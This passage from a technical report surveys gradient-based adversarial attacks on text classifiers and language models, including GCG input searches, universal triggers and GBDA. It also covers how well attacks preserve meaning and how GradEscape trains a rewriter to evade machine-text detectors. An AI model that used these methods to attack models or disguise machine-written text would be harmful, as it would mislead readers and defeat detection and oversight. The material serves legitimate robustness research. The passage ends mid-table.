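Swapping whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words. Few candidates met these conditions, so there were few swaps to rank. With one or two swaps, they could change the label of only 2% of film-review sentences.

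*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) dropped the requirement that the wording stay natural. It searched for a few words that would change the label of almost any text when placed in front of it. The method averages the gradient over a batch of texts, ranks the whole vocabulary by the formula above, and computes the true loss for the best candidates. Three added words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%.

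Wallace and colleagues also tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. When the second sentence did follow from the first, adding the single word "nobody" to it cut two models' accuracy from 89% to below 0.2%. It also cut the accuracy of a third model, whose gradient the search had not used, from 91% to 0.5%. They attribute such results partly to biases in the training data, which all three models had learned.

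### Where the prediction fails

The straight-line prediction can rank first a swap that raises the loss. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, the loss is e², and the current token is at e = 1, where the gradient is 2. The attacker wants to lower the loss and has two candidate replacement tokens.

| Embedding of the candidate | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −2.5 × 2 = −5 | 2.25 − 1 = +1.25 |
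| 0.2 | −0.8 × 2 = −1.6 | 0.04 − 1 = −0.96 |

The candidate at −1.5 looks three times as good but increases the loss. For this loss, the prediction error is exactly the squared distance moved, which is 6.25 for the first candidate and 0.64 for the second. In general, the error is roughly half the curvature of the loss times the squared distance. Attacks on images keep the error small by moving each pixel slightly and then recomputing the gradient, but a token swap has to cover the whole distance to another token at once.

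Later methods therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacements. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes the best-known of these methods, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for inputs to large language models. GCG ranks replacements at every position, samples a batch of swaps from the top of the rankings, runs a forward pass on each, and keeps the one with the lowest true loss. In the example above, it would reject −1.5 and choose 0.2. A poor gradient can still leave good swaps off the shortlist, but GCG will pick the best of the swaps it tests. Because the search tolerates some error in the gradient, the paper replaces the gradient with a prediction of it, which avoids the backward pass.

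Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how well the gradient ranks swaps in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. They wanted to find short texts that strongly activate one internal feature of the model. They started with texts from earlier GCG searches and sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. Helpful swaps came almost equally often from every part of this list, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top.

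When Cardoso and colleagues instead drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, tokens the gradient ranked higher did help more often. So the gradient could separate promising tokens from unpromising ones, but it ordered the promising ones poorly. It also consistently ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting. These results are for the gradients of internal features, and a classifier's gradient may be more or less reliable.

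GCG's results also varied between runs. Runs that started from the same text typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the highest activation the feature reaches on ordinary text. A beam search without gradients beat GCG on 44% of the features. Cardoso and colleagues got better results by combining the two methods. They began with beam search, then alternated between swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps to which the language model assigned high probability.

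### Optimising a distribution over texts

Guo and colleagues' method, GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), gives each position in the text a score for every token in the vocabulary, instead of choosing swaps one at a time. The scores form a matrix, Θ, with one row per position. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, Θ contains 3 million numbers. Softmax turns each row into probabilities, and drawing one token from each row produces a complete text.

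At the start, every score is zero except that of the original token, which is 12 or 15. With 30,000 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%. Gradient descent then shifts probability towards other tokens. The classifier receives Gumbel-softmax mixtures of embeddings in place of real tokens, so the gradient can pass back to Θ. The total loss, averaged over random mixtures, has three terms:

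L(Θ) = margin loss + λ₁ · fluency loss + λ₂ · similarity loss

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. The margin loss is

max(score of the correct label − highest other score + κ, 0)

Suppose a news classifier gives "world" a score of 6 and "business" a score of 2, and κ is 5. The loss is 6 − 2 + 5 = 9. It reaches zero once the score for "business" is 5 higher than the score for "world", and after that only the other two terms influence the text. The loss −log(1 − p) used earlier in this report never reaches zero, so it would keep changing the text to raise the classifier's confidence, making the text less fluent.

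The fluency loss is the negative log-probability of the text under a separate language model. That model must use the same tokens as the classifier, so Guo and colleagues trained one with BERT's vocabulary to attack BERT. Without the fluency loss, one altered news story contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With it, the story contained only real words, although "European Commission" had become "eurozone Union".

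The similarity loss is one minus BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the most similar token of the new text. BERTScore compares tokens using embeddings that depend on context, and it gives more weight to rare words. All three terms have gradients, so the optimisation can balance them against one another. A method that tests individual swaps usually has to treat fluency and similarity as filters that either allow or forbid a swap.

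Gradient descent produces only a distribution over texts, and a low loss on mixtures does not guarantee that a text drawn from that distribution will fool the classifier. GBDA therefore draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one that does. If each draw had a 5% chance of fooling the classifier, at least one of 100 draws would succeed 99.4% of the time. Repeated draws also help because GBDA chooses each token independently, so some draws combine tokens that don't belong together. If the distribution were evenly split between "New York" and "Los Angeles", half of the draws would be "New Angeles" or "Los York".

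The classifier normally receives plain text and divides it into tokens itself, so its tokens can differ from those GBDA chose. For example, GBDA might produce "jui" and "cy", which the classifier would split as "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after the text had been re-tokenized.

In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) dealt with the gap between mixtures and tokens during optimisation. To the margin loss on the mixtures, which helps the search explore, they added the same loss computed on the most probable token at each altered position, which measures whether the text would work with real tokens. Their method creates misspellings by replacing pieces of words, and it penalises replacements that look different from the original.

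### How well GBDA worked

The table shows the percentage accuracy of BERT classifiers before and after several attacks. Lower accuracy after an attack means the attack is stronger. BERT-Attack, BAE and TextFooler replace words without using gradients. In the column headed "through GPT-2", GBDA optimised the distribution against a GPT-2 classifier and then tried up to 1,000 draws from it on BERT. For sentence pairs, the table gives two figures for each attack.

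| Task | Before | GBDA, BERT's gradient | GBDA through GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | BAE | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 95.1 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 12.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 6.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 24.0 | 13.6 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 84.6 | 7.1 and 10.2 | 2.3 and 10.8 | 7.9 and 11.9 | 25.4 and 36.2 | 9.6 and 25.3 |

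Guo and colleagues point out that attacks on image classifiers can reduce accuracy to zero on almost every task, while BERT-Attack, arguably the best text attack at the time, left BERT with 10.6% accuracy on news. GBDA reduced this to 2.5%, closing most of the gap, but accuracy doesn't measure how noticeable the changes are.

Part of the improvement comes from GBDA's access to BERT's gradients, since BERT-Attack had only BERT's outputs. GBDA through GPT-2 is a fairer comparison, and it left BERT with 8.8% accuracy on news. This version needed only BERT's labels, not the probabilities that BERT-Attack required. It also used about half as many queries to BERT (107 against 213), not counting the work done on GPT-2. On Yelp reviews, this version beat the one using BERT's own gradient, probably because it had ten times as many draws.

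### An earlier attack with Gumbel-softmax

Guo and colleagues describe GBDA as the first general-purpose gradient-based attack on transformers. The claim depends on all of those qualifiers. Wallace and colleagues had already used a gradient-ranked search on GPT-2, which is a transformer, in 2019. In 2018, Yang, Chen and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* to attack older kinds of text classifier, convolutional and recurrent networks.

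Their Gumbel Attack trains one network to pick the words to change and another to pick the replacements, using the gradient of a fixed classifier. The trained networks can then alter new texts without using the classifier or optimising each text separately. This is a simple case of training a generator against a fixed classifier, seven years before Meng and colleagues did so with a text detector. It was far more limited, since it replaced a set number of words with others from a list of 500 common ones, and its loss had no term for fluency or meaning.

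Yang and colleagues compared the Gumbel Attack with their Greedy Attack, which needs no gradient. The Greedy Attack blanks out each word in turn to find the most important ones, then tries every word on the list in those positions. Replacing two words in a 326-word film review this way takes about 1,300 runs of the classifier. The Greedy Attack reduced accuracy by 75%, and the Gumbel Attack by only 25%. The Gumbel Attack was the fastest method they tested, even including its training time. But the Gumbel-softmax estimates varied so much that training was difficult with the limited number of film reviews, so Yang and colleagues had to begin training the replacement network with scores from the Greedy Attack.

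### Substituting words without a gradient

Methods like BERT-Attack and TextFooler became the usual way to test text classifiers. They typically work in three stages:

1. Delete or mask each word in turn and record how much the classifier's output changes. This ranks the words by importance.
2. For the most important word, list possible substitutes from a thesaurus, from words with similar embeddings, or from a language model that fills in blanks.
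3. Try each substitute, keep the one that harms the classifier most, and move on to the next word until the label changes.

A text of 20 words with ten substitutes for each has about 7 × 10²⁰ altered versions, too many to try. Working through the words in order takes at most a few hundred queries.

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) tested whether a gradient would improve the first stage. They ranked words by the size of the gradient at each word's embedding, and compared this ranking with masking and with a random order. The table shows their results against BERT, with substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings. They also ran a beam search, which considers every position at each step.

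| Method | Success on Yelp reviews | Queries | Success on short film reviews | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.3% | 279 | 48.8% | 49 |
| Order by size of gradient | 77.6% | 189 | 56.6% | 46 |
| Order by effect of masking | 92.3% | 344 | 53.6% | 58 |
| Beam search | 95.6% | 19,810 | 81.2% | 632 |

On the longer Yelp reviews, ordering words by gradient worked only slightly better than a random order and much worse than ordering them by masking. On short film reviews, it worked slightly better than masking. The gradient order saved queries in both cases because one backward pass ranks all the words. With two other sources of substitutes, the three orders differed by less than four percentage points on Yelp reviews.

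The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives a reason for the weak results. The size of a gradient shows how sensitive the classifier is to a word's embedding, but the effect of replacing the word also depends on the direction in which the embedding moves. If the directions from a word to its synonyms are all at right angles to the gradient, replacing the word may do little, however large the gradient is.

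Gradients are most useful when there are too many candidates to test, as when an attacker will accept any token and has to rank the whole vocabulary at every position. An attacker who wants a plausible synonym may have only ten or fifty candidates and can try them all, which probably explains much of the preference for gradient-free methods. These methods also need no access to the classifier's internals, and a forward pass takes less compute than a forward and backward pass.

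In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of method on film-review sentences. Their own method applies gradients to a short list of plausible substitutes from a language model. It jointly relaxes the choices of which positions to change and which words to put there, and computes the loss on real words sampled from the result. They attacked an ordinary BERT classifier and one also trained on examples from TextFooler.

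| Attack | Uses gradients | Success on ordinary BERT | Success on hardened BERT | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | No | 82.8% | 43.6% | 1.0 |
| BERT-Attack | No | 86.4% | 76.4% | 1.7 |
| BAE | No | 86.6% | 77.5% | 1.2 |
| GBDA | Yes | 85.7% | 79.7% | 11.4 |
| TextGrad | Yes | 93.5% | 81.8% | 3.7 |

GBDA had no advantage over BERT-Attack or BAE on the ordinary classifier and took seven to ten times as long. Guo and colleagues had reported that it was about as fast as BERT-Attack, so the difference in speed may depend on the texts or the implementation. TextGrad had the highest success rates and produced the most fluent text by Hou and colleagues' measure. Gradients can therefore improve word substitution, but the gain was only seven percentage points on the ordinary classifier and four on the hardened one.

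The older gradient-free methods nevertheless remained standard. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) still tests its defence with TextFooler and two other methods from 2018 and 2019. It notes that TextAttack, a widely used software package for such tests, offers little support for newer methods. Nearly all the attacks on machine-text detectors that *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) describes are black-box word substitutions. Some recent work, such as *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025), tries to reduce the number of queries these methods need rather than replace them with gradient-based ones.

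### Recent comparisons

A2T, an attack that ranks words by gradient and then tries substitutes, did worse than TextFooler, a black-box attack, in one recent study of BERT classifiers and better in another. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), A2T succeeded on 25% of texts and TextFooler on 67%, against the same classifier. In *WADBERT* (2026), a version of A2T was the most effective attack on a detector of malicious web requests, ahead of TextFooler, BERT-Attack and two other black-box methods. The attacks also differ in the substitutes they allow, so neither result isolates the effect of the gradient.

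The success of a search over a large language model's inputs depends heavily on details other than the gradient. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition to find inputs that make a model output given strings. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the output matched, universal triggers scored 0.03, GBDA 0.06 and the standard version of GCG 0.07, while the winning team's version of GCG scored 0.99. Simple evolutionary searches, which make random changes and keep the best results without using a gradient, could also get high scores.

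*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four language models, giving each the same amount of computation. HotFlip came last, and GBDA was near the bottom. The best method, a variant of GCG, had an average rank of about 3. Replacing its gradient with random numbers worsened its average rank to about 5, a statistically significant difference, so the gradient did help. But even with a random shortlist of swaps, the method did nearly as well as standard gradient-based GCG (average rank 4.5), because both compute the true loss before accepting a swap.

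## Why text has no invisible change

Even with differentiable sampling, text would still lack the invisible changes that images allow. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by 1/255 of the brightness range without anyone noticing, and changes of that size defeated the detector that Carlini and Farid attacked. The smallest edit to a text adds, deletes or replaces one character, and a reader can see it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. One narrow exception is a change to a text's character encoding that doesn't show on the screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied such changes in *Bad Characters*, but they leave the wording as it was and don't help a generator that has to choose words.

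If a limit on pixel changes is small enough, any combination of changes within it leaves the image looking the same to a person, so the attacker can follow the gradient without checking what the image still shows. A limit on the number of edits to a text gives no such guarantee. Morris and colleagues changed "film" to "films" in a short review, which hardly affected its meaning but flipped a BERT classifier's label from negative to positive. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" is also a one-word edit, but it spoils the compliment. Guo and colleagues note that inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

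Most attacks that replace words therefore try to preserve the text's meaning rather than its appearance, and they need some way to measure it.

### Substitutes for a pixel limit

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity." People rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent to it, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding "not" after "may" in the original sentence reverses its claim. The table compares both versions with the original.

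| Measure | Paraphrase | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in words (lower is closer) | 3 | 1 |
| ROUGE-1 (higher is closer) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2 (higher is closer) | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity (higher is closer) | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines ROUGE-1 as the share of the original's words that also occur in the new text, and ROUGE-2 as the same share for two-word sequences. For the last row, a network turns each sentence into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. All four measures put the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase.

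Overlap also does badly on larger samples. In *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025), a study of software descriptions, ROUGE averaged 55 out of 100 for paraphrases and 50 for pairs with different meanings. Sentence embeddings do better than the polar bear example suggests. Cao found that they ranked the paraphrase above the negation in 77% of cases where people had rated the paraphrase 0.8 or higher, but only about half the time for looser paraphrases, rated between 0.6 and 0.8.

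Guo and colleagues' attack measures similarity with BERTScore, which *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) reports agrees with human judgments better than earlier measures did. But in the version the attack uses, adding "not" to a sentence still leaves every original token with a match, so the score falls only as much as the new word changes the other tokens' embeddings. BERTScore can also miss changes to numbers. In an example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the score by 0.28%. *MedMeta* (2026) had language models write conclusions from medical studies and from versions of those studies with negated findings. The average BERTScore was between 0.835 and 0.855 for the original studies and between 0.840 and 0.845 for the negated versions.

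Special training can correct some of these errors. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) tested BLEURT-20, a network trained to predict human ratings of a text. On a benchmark of how strongly measures react to errors, it scored 0.15 for a negation and 0.05 for a changed number, compared with 0.08 for lowercasing the whole text. Their version, trained on negated sentences, scored 0.93 for negation but only 0.09 for a changed number.

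Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, is computed without the original text, so it cannot flag a change from "I will be there" to "I won't be there", which are both ordinary English. Grammar checkers have the same limitation, and they also miss errors. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, put an average of 4.4 verbs per text into the wrong form, and a widely used checker found about one error per text.

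An entailment check uses a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Chen and Eger (2022) found in *MENLI* that such checks are much more robust to factual errors than similarity measures based on BERT. A check in one direction still accepts omissions, because "The horse is white" follows from "The horse is white and lame". Checking both directions fixes this if the model is right both times.

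### How often published attacks kept the meaning

In the human evaluation for *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, judges compared 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered sentence pairs with the originals. They marked each as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the sentence pairs.

Morris and colleagues got a much less favourable result when they asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They didn't ask about similarity because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words. They collected ten answers for each of 100 successful examples per attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older attack, GeneticAttack, 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly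 romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". By a grammar checker's count, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals.

They then tightened TextFooler's limits until judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. They raised the minimum similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 between a word and its replacement and to 0.98 between whole texts, and they ruled out swaps that added an error the grammar checker recognised. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

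| Texts | Meaning kept, before | Meaning kept, after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the original success depended on poor substitutes. When Morris and colleagues removed only the limit on word similarity, the success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%. The last two rows are for entailment models, so swaps within the stricter limits can sometimes fool an entailment check too.

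The low success rates after tightening may be too pessimistic, because the stricter limits also exclude many swaps that people accept. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make this point in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, yet their own estimate is even harsher. They estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning, based on ratings of single swaps. Crowd workers rated 100 swaps in context for each of four attacks, and the share they accepted ranged from 3% for BAE to 24% for TextFooler. The researchers then treated an attack as valid only if every swap in it was acceptable. At 24% per swap, a text with two swaps has a 6% chance of being valid, and one with three has about a 1% chance. This calculation assumes that swaps are independent, and one doubtful word is enough to invalidate a long text.

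Chiang and Lee traced much of the problem to the lists of substitutes. They examined 26,600 swaps made by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the thesaurus WordNet. Only 20% of the replacements were synonyms of the word as used in the sentence, while 75% belonged to another sense of the word. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but "I highly urge it" makes no sense in a film review. Sentence embeddings did not reveal these errors. Replacing words with their antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with true synonyms.

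In the largest human study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people read a selection from more than 3,000 reviews, some of them altered by one of nine attacks. Participants mislabelled 28% of the altered texts (13% to 45%, depending on the attack) and 11% of the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. When they saw both versions, they rated how well the meaning had been preserved at 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4.

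These results are milder than the estimate by Hauser and colleagues, mainly because edits are less likely to change a text's label than its meaning. A review can remain positive after several of its statements have changed. This may be good enough for an attack on a sentiment classifier, but someone who wants a text rewritten usually needs the statements to stay the same too.

### Language models as judges

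Recent studies often use a language model to judge altered texts because it is cheaper than paying people. *LBA* (2026) tested five attacks on BERT that see only the classifier's labels, and asked GPT-4o to label the altered texts. On short film reviews, GPT-4o labelled 61% to 66% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 91.5% of the originals. It rated only 28% to 38% of the altered texts as fully understandable. On long film reviews, it labelled 89% to 92% of the altered texts correctly for four of the five attacks, probably because a long review expresses its opinion many times. Ten volunteers labelled 50 texts per attack from a similar run, and their accuracy on short reviews was close to GPT-4o's, at 63% to 70%.

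Other tests suggest that these judges are about as consistent as individual people. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a language model judged whether 150 rewritten prompts kept their meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the two people was 0.68 and 0.64, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.63. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used 529 pairs of original and edited reviews, and the better of its two judges matched the majority human label in 92% of comparisons, as often as a single worker did. But the judges rejected half of the edits that people had considered correct, partly for reasons the human labels did not cover, along with 84% of the failed edits.

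A judge can also give a high score to a rewriter that changes almost nothing. *perturber* (2026) therefore reports edit distance with the judge's verdicts, so that a "same meaning" verdict counts as evidence only if the wording has really changed. Small changes to a text can also manipulate a judge's verdict, as several studies cited in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found.

### When nobody sees the original

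All of these evaluations compare an altered text with its original. But when a person runs a machine-written draft through a rewriting model, the reader sees only the result, which has to be fluent and have the right content but does not have to resemble the draft. Morris and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey of attacks, where limits on edit distance apply to word swaps but not to general paraphrasing.

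This gives a rewriter far more freedom. The polar bear paraphrase changes three of a sentence's seven words, whereas TextFooler under the stricter limits changed an average of 11% of the words in short film reviews. A rewriter can also merge sentences, reorder an argument or replace a whole phrase, which avoids the awkwardness of forcing a new word into an old sentence. Awkward wording can make readers suspect a change even when they don't have the original for comparison. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected alteration in 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but in only 26% of those they found very clear.

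Detector evasion is also easier because rewording a text can't change its correct label. If an attack on a sentiment classifier changes "riveting" to "baffling", the review may have become negative, in which case the classifier has made no mistake. A detector's correct label depends on where the text came from. Everything a rewriting model produces is machine-made, so the detector is wrong whenever it labels one of those texts human.

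Image generators have the same freedom when they train against a detector. The penalty in PROBE, for instance, allows objects to move and textures to change. The lack of an invisible edit therefore explains why adversarial examples are harder to make for text than for images, but it is a much weaker explanation for why so few text generators are trained on a detector's loss.

The need to preserve meaning still limits what a rewriter can do. A personal essay can express the same idea in many ways, but names, quantities, quotations and legal conditions leave little choice of wording. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) calls replacing "Congress" with "Senate" in a news story subtle, but the Senate is only one of the two chambers of Congress. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* warns that a rewrite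 may keep most of the words while changing a negation, a cause, a condition or who did what to whom.

Training can make such errors more common. A rewriter's loss usually combines the detector's score with a measure of similarity, as in the consistency losses of *GradEscape*, and training can exploit mistakes in either one. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) showed this for the similarity measure alone. As Chiang and Lee describe it, the attack replaced words with their antonyms while keeping the sentence embeddings as similar as possible. If a changed number or an added "not" lowers the detector's score and barely reduces the similarity score, training will favour it. A high similarity score after training is therefore weak evidence that the meaning survived, unless it comes from a measure or a judge that the training did not use.

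## Training a rewriting model on a text detector's gradient

Zhao and Stamm trained a network to alter images until a frozen detector accepted them as real. The closest counterpart for text is GradEscape, which Meng and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. GradEscape uses the detector's gradient to learn to reword machine-written text. During training, the detector receives mixtures of embeddings instead of chosen words, so the gradient can pass back to the rewriting model.

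### From the detector's loss to the rewriter's weights

GradEscape is a sequence-to-sequence model. One part, the encoder, reads the whole input text. The other part, the decoder, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position of the output. Normally a search procedure would then turn these probabilities into words, but Meng and colleagues intercept them first. Each training step has four parts:

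1. The rewriter reads a machine-written text and computes a row of probabilities for each output position.
2. Each row multiplies the detector's embedding table. The result is an average of the detector's embeddings, weighted by those probabilities.
3. The frozen detector reads the sequence of averages and estimates the probability p that a machine wrote the text.
4. The gradient of the loss passes back through the detector, the embedding table and the softmax to the rewriter's weights, which are the only numbers that change.

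Suppose the input describes some results as "significant". At that position, the rewriter gives "significant" a probability of 0.6, "important" 0.3 and "large" 0.1. A toy detector represents these words by the numbers 2, 1 and −1, and converts its input into p with the logistic function. It receives the mixture 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.4, so p is 0.80 and the loss −log(1 − p) is 1.62. The gradient with respect to the rewriter's scores for the three words is (0.29, −0.10, −0.19). A training step therefore makes "significant" less likely and the other two more likely. It raises the score most for "large", the word this detector rates as least machine-like.

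Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) used this multiplication before GradEscape, in *Spinning Language Models*. They called the mixtures "pseudo-words" and used them to pass a sentiment classifier's loss back into models that summarise or translate. They explained that such training need not ruin the output, because an article has many acceptable summaries and the model can favour those that the classifier scores well. The same applies to rewriting, since a text can be reworded in many acceptable ways.

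Researchers on style transfer, which rewrites a text to change its tone but not its content, used similar methods even earlier. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators*, trained a rewriter by backpropagation through a continuous approximation of sampling. They used a language model as the discriminator because a classifier's signal can be unstable and is sometimes too weak to train a rewriter to write fluently. Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, multiplied the rewriter's probabilities by a style classifier's embedding table, as in the second step above.

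By 2025, researchers had been training text generators through other networks' gradients for several years. GradEscape was new mainly in using a detector of machine text as the other network. Non-differentiable sampling is therefore a poor explanation for why nobody had trained a generator through a detector's gradient sooner.

### Keeping the rewrite close to the original

A rewriter that trained only on the detector's loss could return any string the detector accepts. GradEscape's total loss therefore has two further terms:

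L = L_detector + α · L_tokens + β · L_meaning

L_detector is the classification loss. L_tokens is low when the rewriter gives high probability to the tokens of the input text, and L_meaning is low when the rewritten text means nearly the same as the input. The weights α and β set how much these two terms count. Zhao and Stamm's loss for images has the same structure, but it needs only one measure of closeness, the average change to a pixel.

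A loss like L_tokens is usually the negative log of the original token's probability. For "significant" that is −log 0.6 = 0.51, and its gradient is (−0.40, 0.30, 0.10), which pulls the rewriter back towards the original word. With α = 1 and no meaning term, the combined gradient is (−0.11, 0.20, −0.09), and the rewriter becomes more likely to keep "significant". With α = 0.5 it is (0.09, 0.05, −0.14), and the rewriter moves towards "large". In effect, α sets how strong the detector's gradient against a word must be before the rewriter moves away from that word.

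Liu, Neubig and Wieting's experiments show what a rewriter can do when these extra terms are too weak. They trained GPT-2 to turn positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, with rewards based on a sentiment classifier, similarity to the original and fluency. On Yelp reviews, an early version without the fluency reward learned to put one strongly emotional word at the front and leave the rest almost unchanged. The classifier labeled 95.2% of its output with the target sentiment, but only 58.4% after Liu and colleagues deleted the first word of each sentence. Adding a discriminator to assess whether the text looked natural mostly fixed this, and deleting the first words then lowered accuracy only from 94.2% to 88.2%.

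On Amazon reviews, the rewriter exploited an imbalance in the classifier's training data. The word "game" occurred 7,548 times in negative training reviews and only 58 times in positive ones, so the classifier associated it with negative reviews. When the rewriter trained against a fixed copy of this classifier, it used "game" 291 times in rewriting 500 positive reviews, none of which had contained the word. Liu and colleagues had to keep updating the classifier during training to prevent this, which made it a discriminator.

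Meng and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis for text detectors, tracing the weakness mainly to a difference in style between the human and machine texts in the training data. A detector that has learned this difference will accept a machine text once its style has changed, much as the sentiment classifier accepted "game". But unlike turning a product into a game, changing the style can leave the content intact, so detectors are an easier target for a rewriter that also has to preserve meaning.

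### Why mixtures do less harm here than in text GANs

In a text GAN, the discriminator can learn to identify the generator's output because it consists of probability mixtures, while real text does not. *TextKD-GAN* (Haidar and Rezagholizadeh, 2019) addressed this by using an autoencoder to reconstruct each real sentence as a sequence of probabilities, which the discriminator compared with the generator's. This raised the BLEU score for four-character sequences from 0.30 to 0.38 on one set of sentences and from 0.11 to 0.13 on a more varied set.

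A frozen detector cannot learn this trick, but mixtures are unlike its training data. *Token Encoding for Semantic Recovery* (2026) gives this mismatch as the reason for using the straight-through estimator instead of feeding mixtures to a frozen sentence-embedding network.

One possible explanation for GradEscape's success is that L_tokens keeps each row of probabilities close to a single token. At most positions, a generator writing from scratch has many plausible continuations, while a rewriter that is given the source text and penalized for departing from it can put nearly all its probability on one word.

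Experiments on language models support the idea that such mixtures behave like real tokens. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) studied models that reason by feeding mixtures of embeddings back to themselves. At regular intervals, they replaced one mixture with its most probable token and compared the model's internal state with and without the replacement. The average similarity was 0.998 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.996 for one with 32 billion, where 1 means the states point in the same direction. The mixtures were already very uneven, with an average spread about equal to that of a two-token mixture with 98% of the weight on one token in the smaller model and 96% in the larger. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models given such mixtures rely mostly on the most probable token.

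Optimised embeddings with no such anchor can fail completely when converted to real tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched over embeddings and found a suffix that made a language model answer in German. When each embedding was replaced with that of the nearest real token, the model gave no German answers.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested language models, though, and did not search for mixtures that would mislead them, whereas training a rewriter against a detector does involve such a search. Carlini and Farid's attack on images showed that even a small difference can strongly affect a detector's output if it points in the right direction, and a high average similarity does not rule this out.

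The explanation also has a problem, because if every row stayed close to its original token, the rewriter would return the text unchanged and the detector would still catch it. The rewriter has to prefer a new word at some positions. At those positions, L_tokens discourages it from moving all the probability to the new word, because it rewards any probability left on the old one. Suppose that moving probability from the old word to a new one lowers the detector's loss in proportion to the amount moved, and that moving all of it lowers the loss by c. If α is 1 and c is above 1, the total loss is smallest when the new word has a probability of 1 − 1/c. The table shows three cases, assuming that the rewriter later outputs the most probable word.

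| Possible gain, c | Probability of the new word | Gain on the mixture in training | Word in the finished text | Gain in the finished text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
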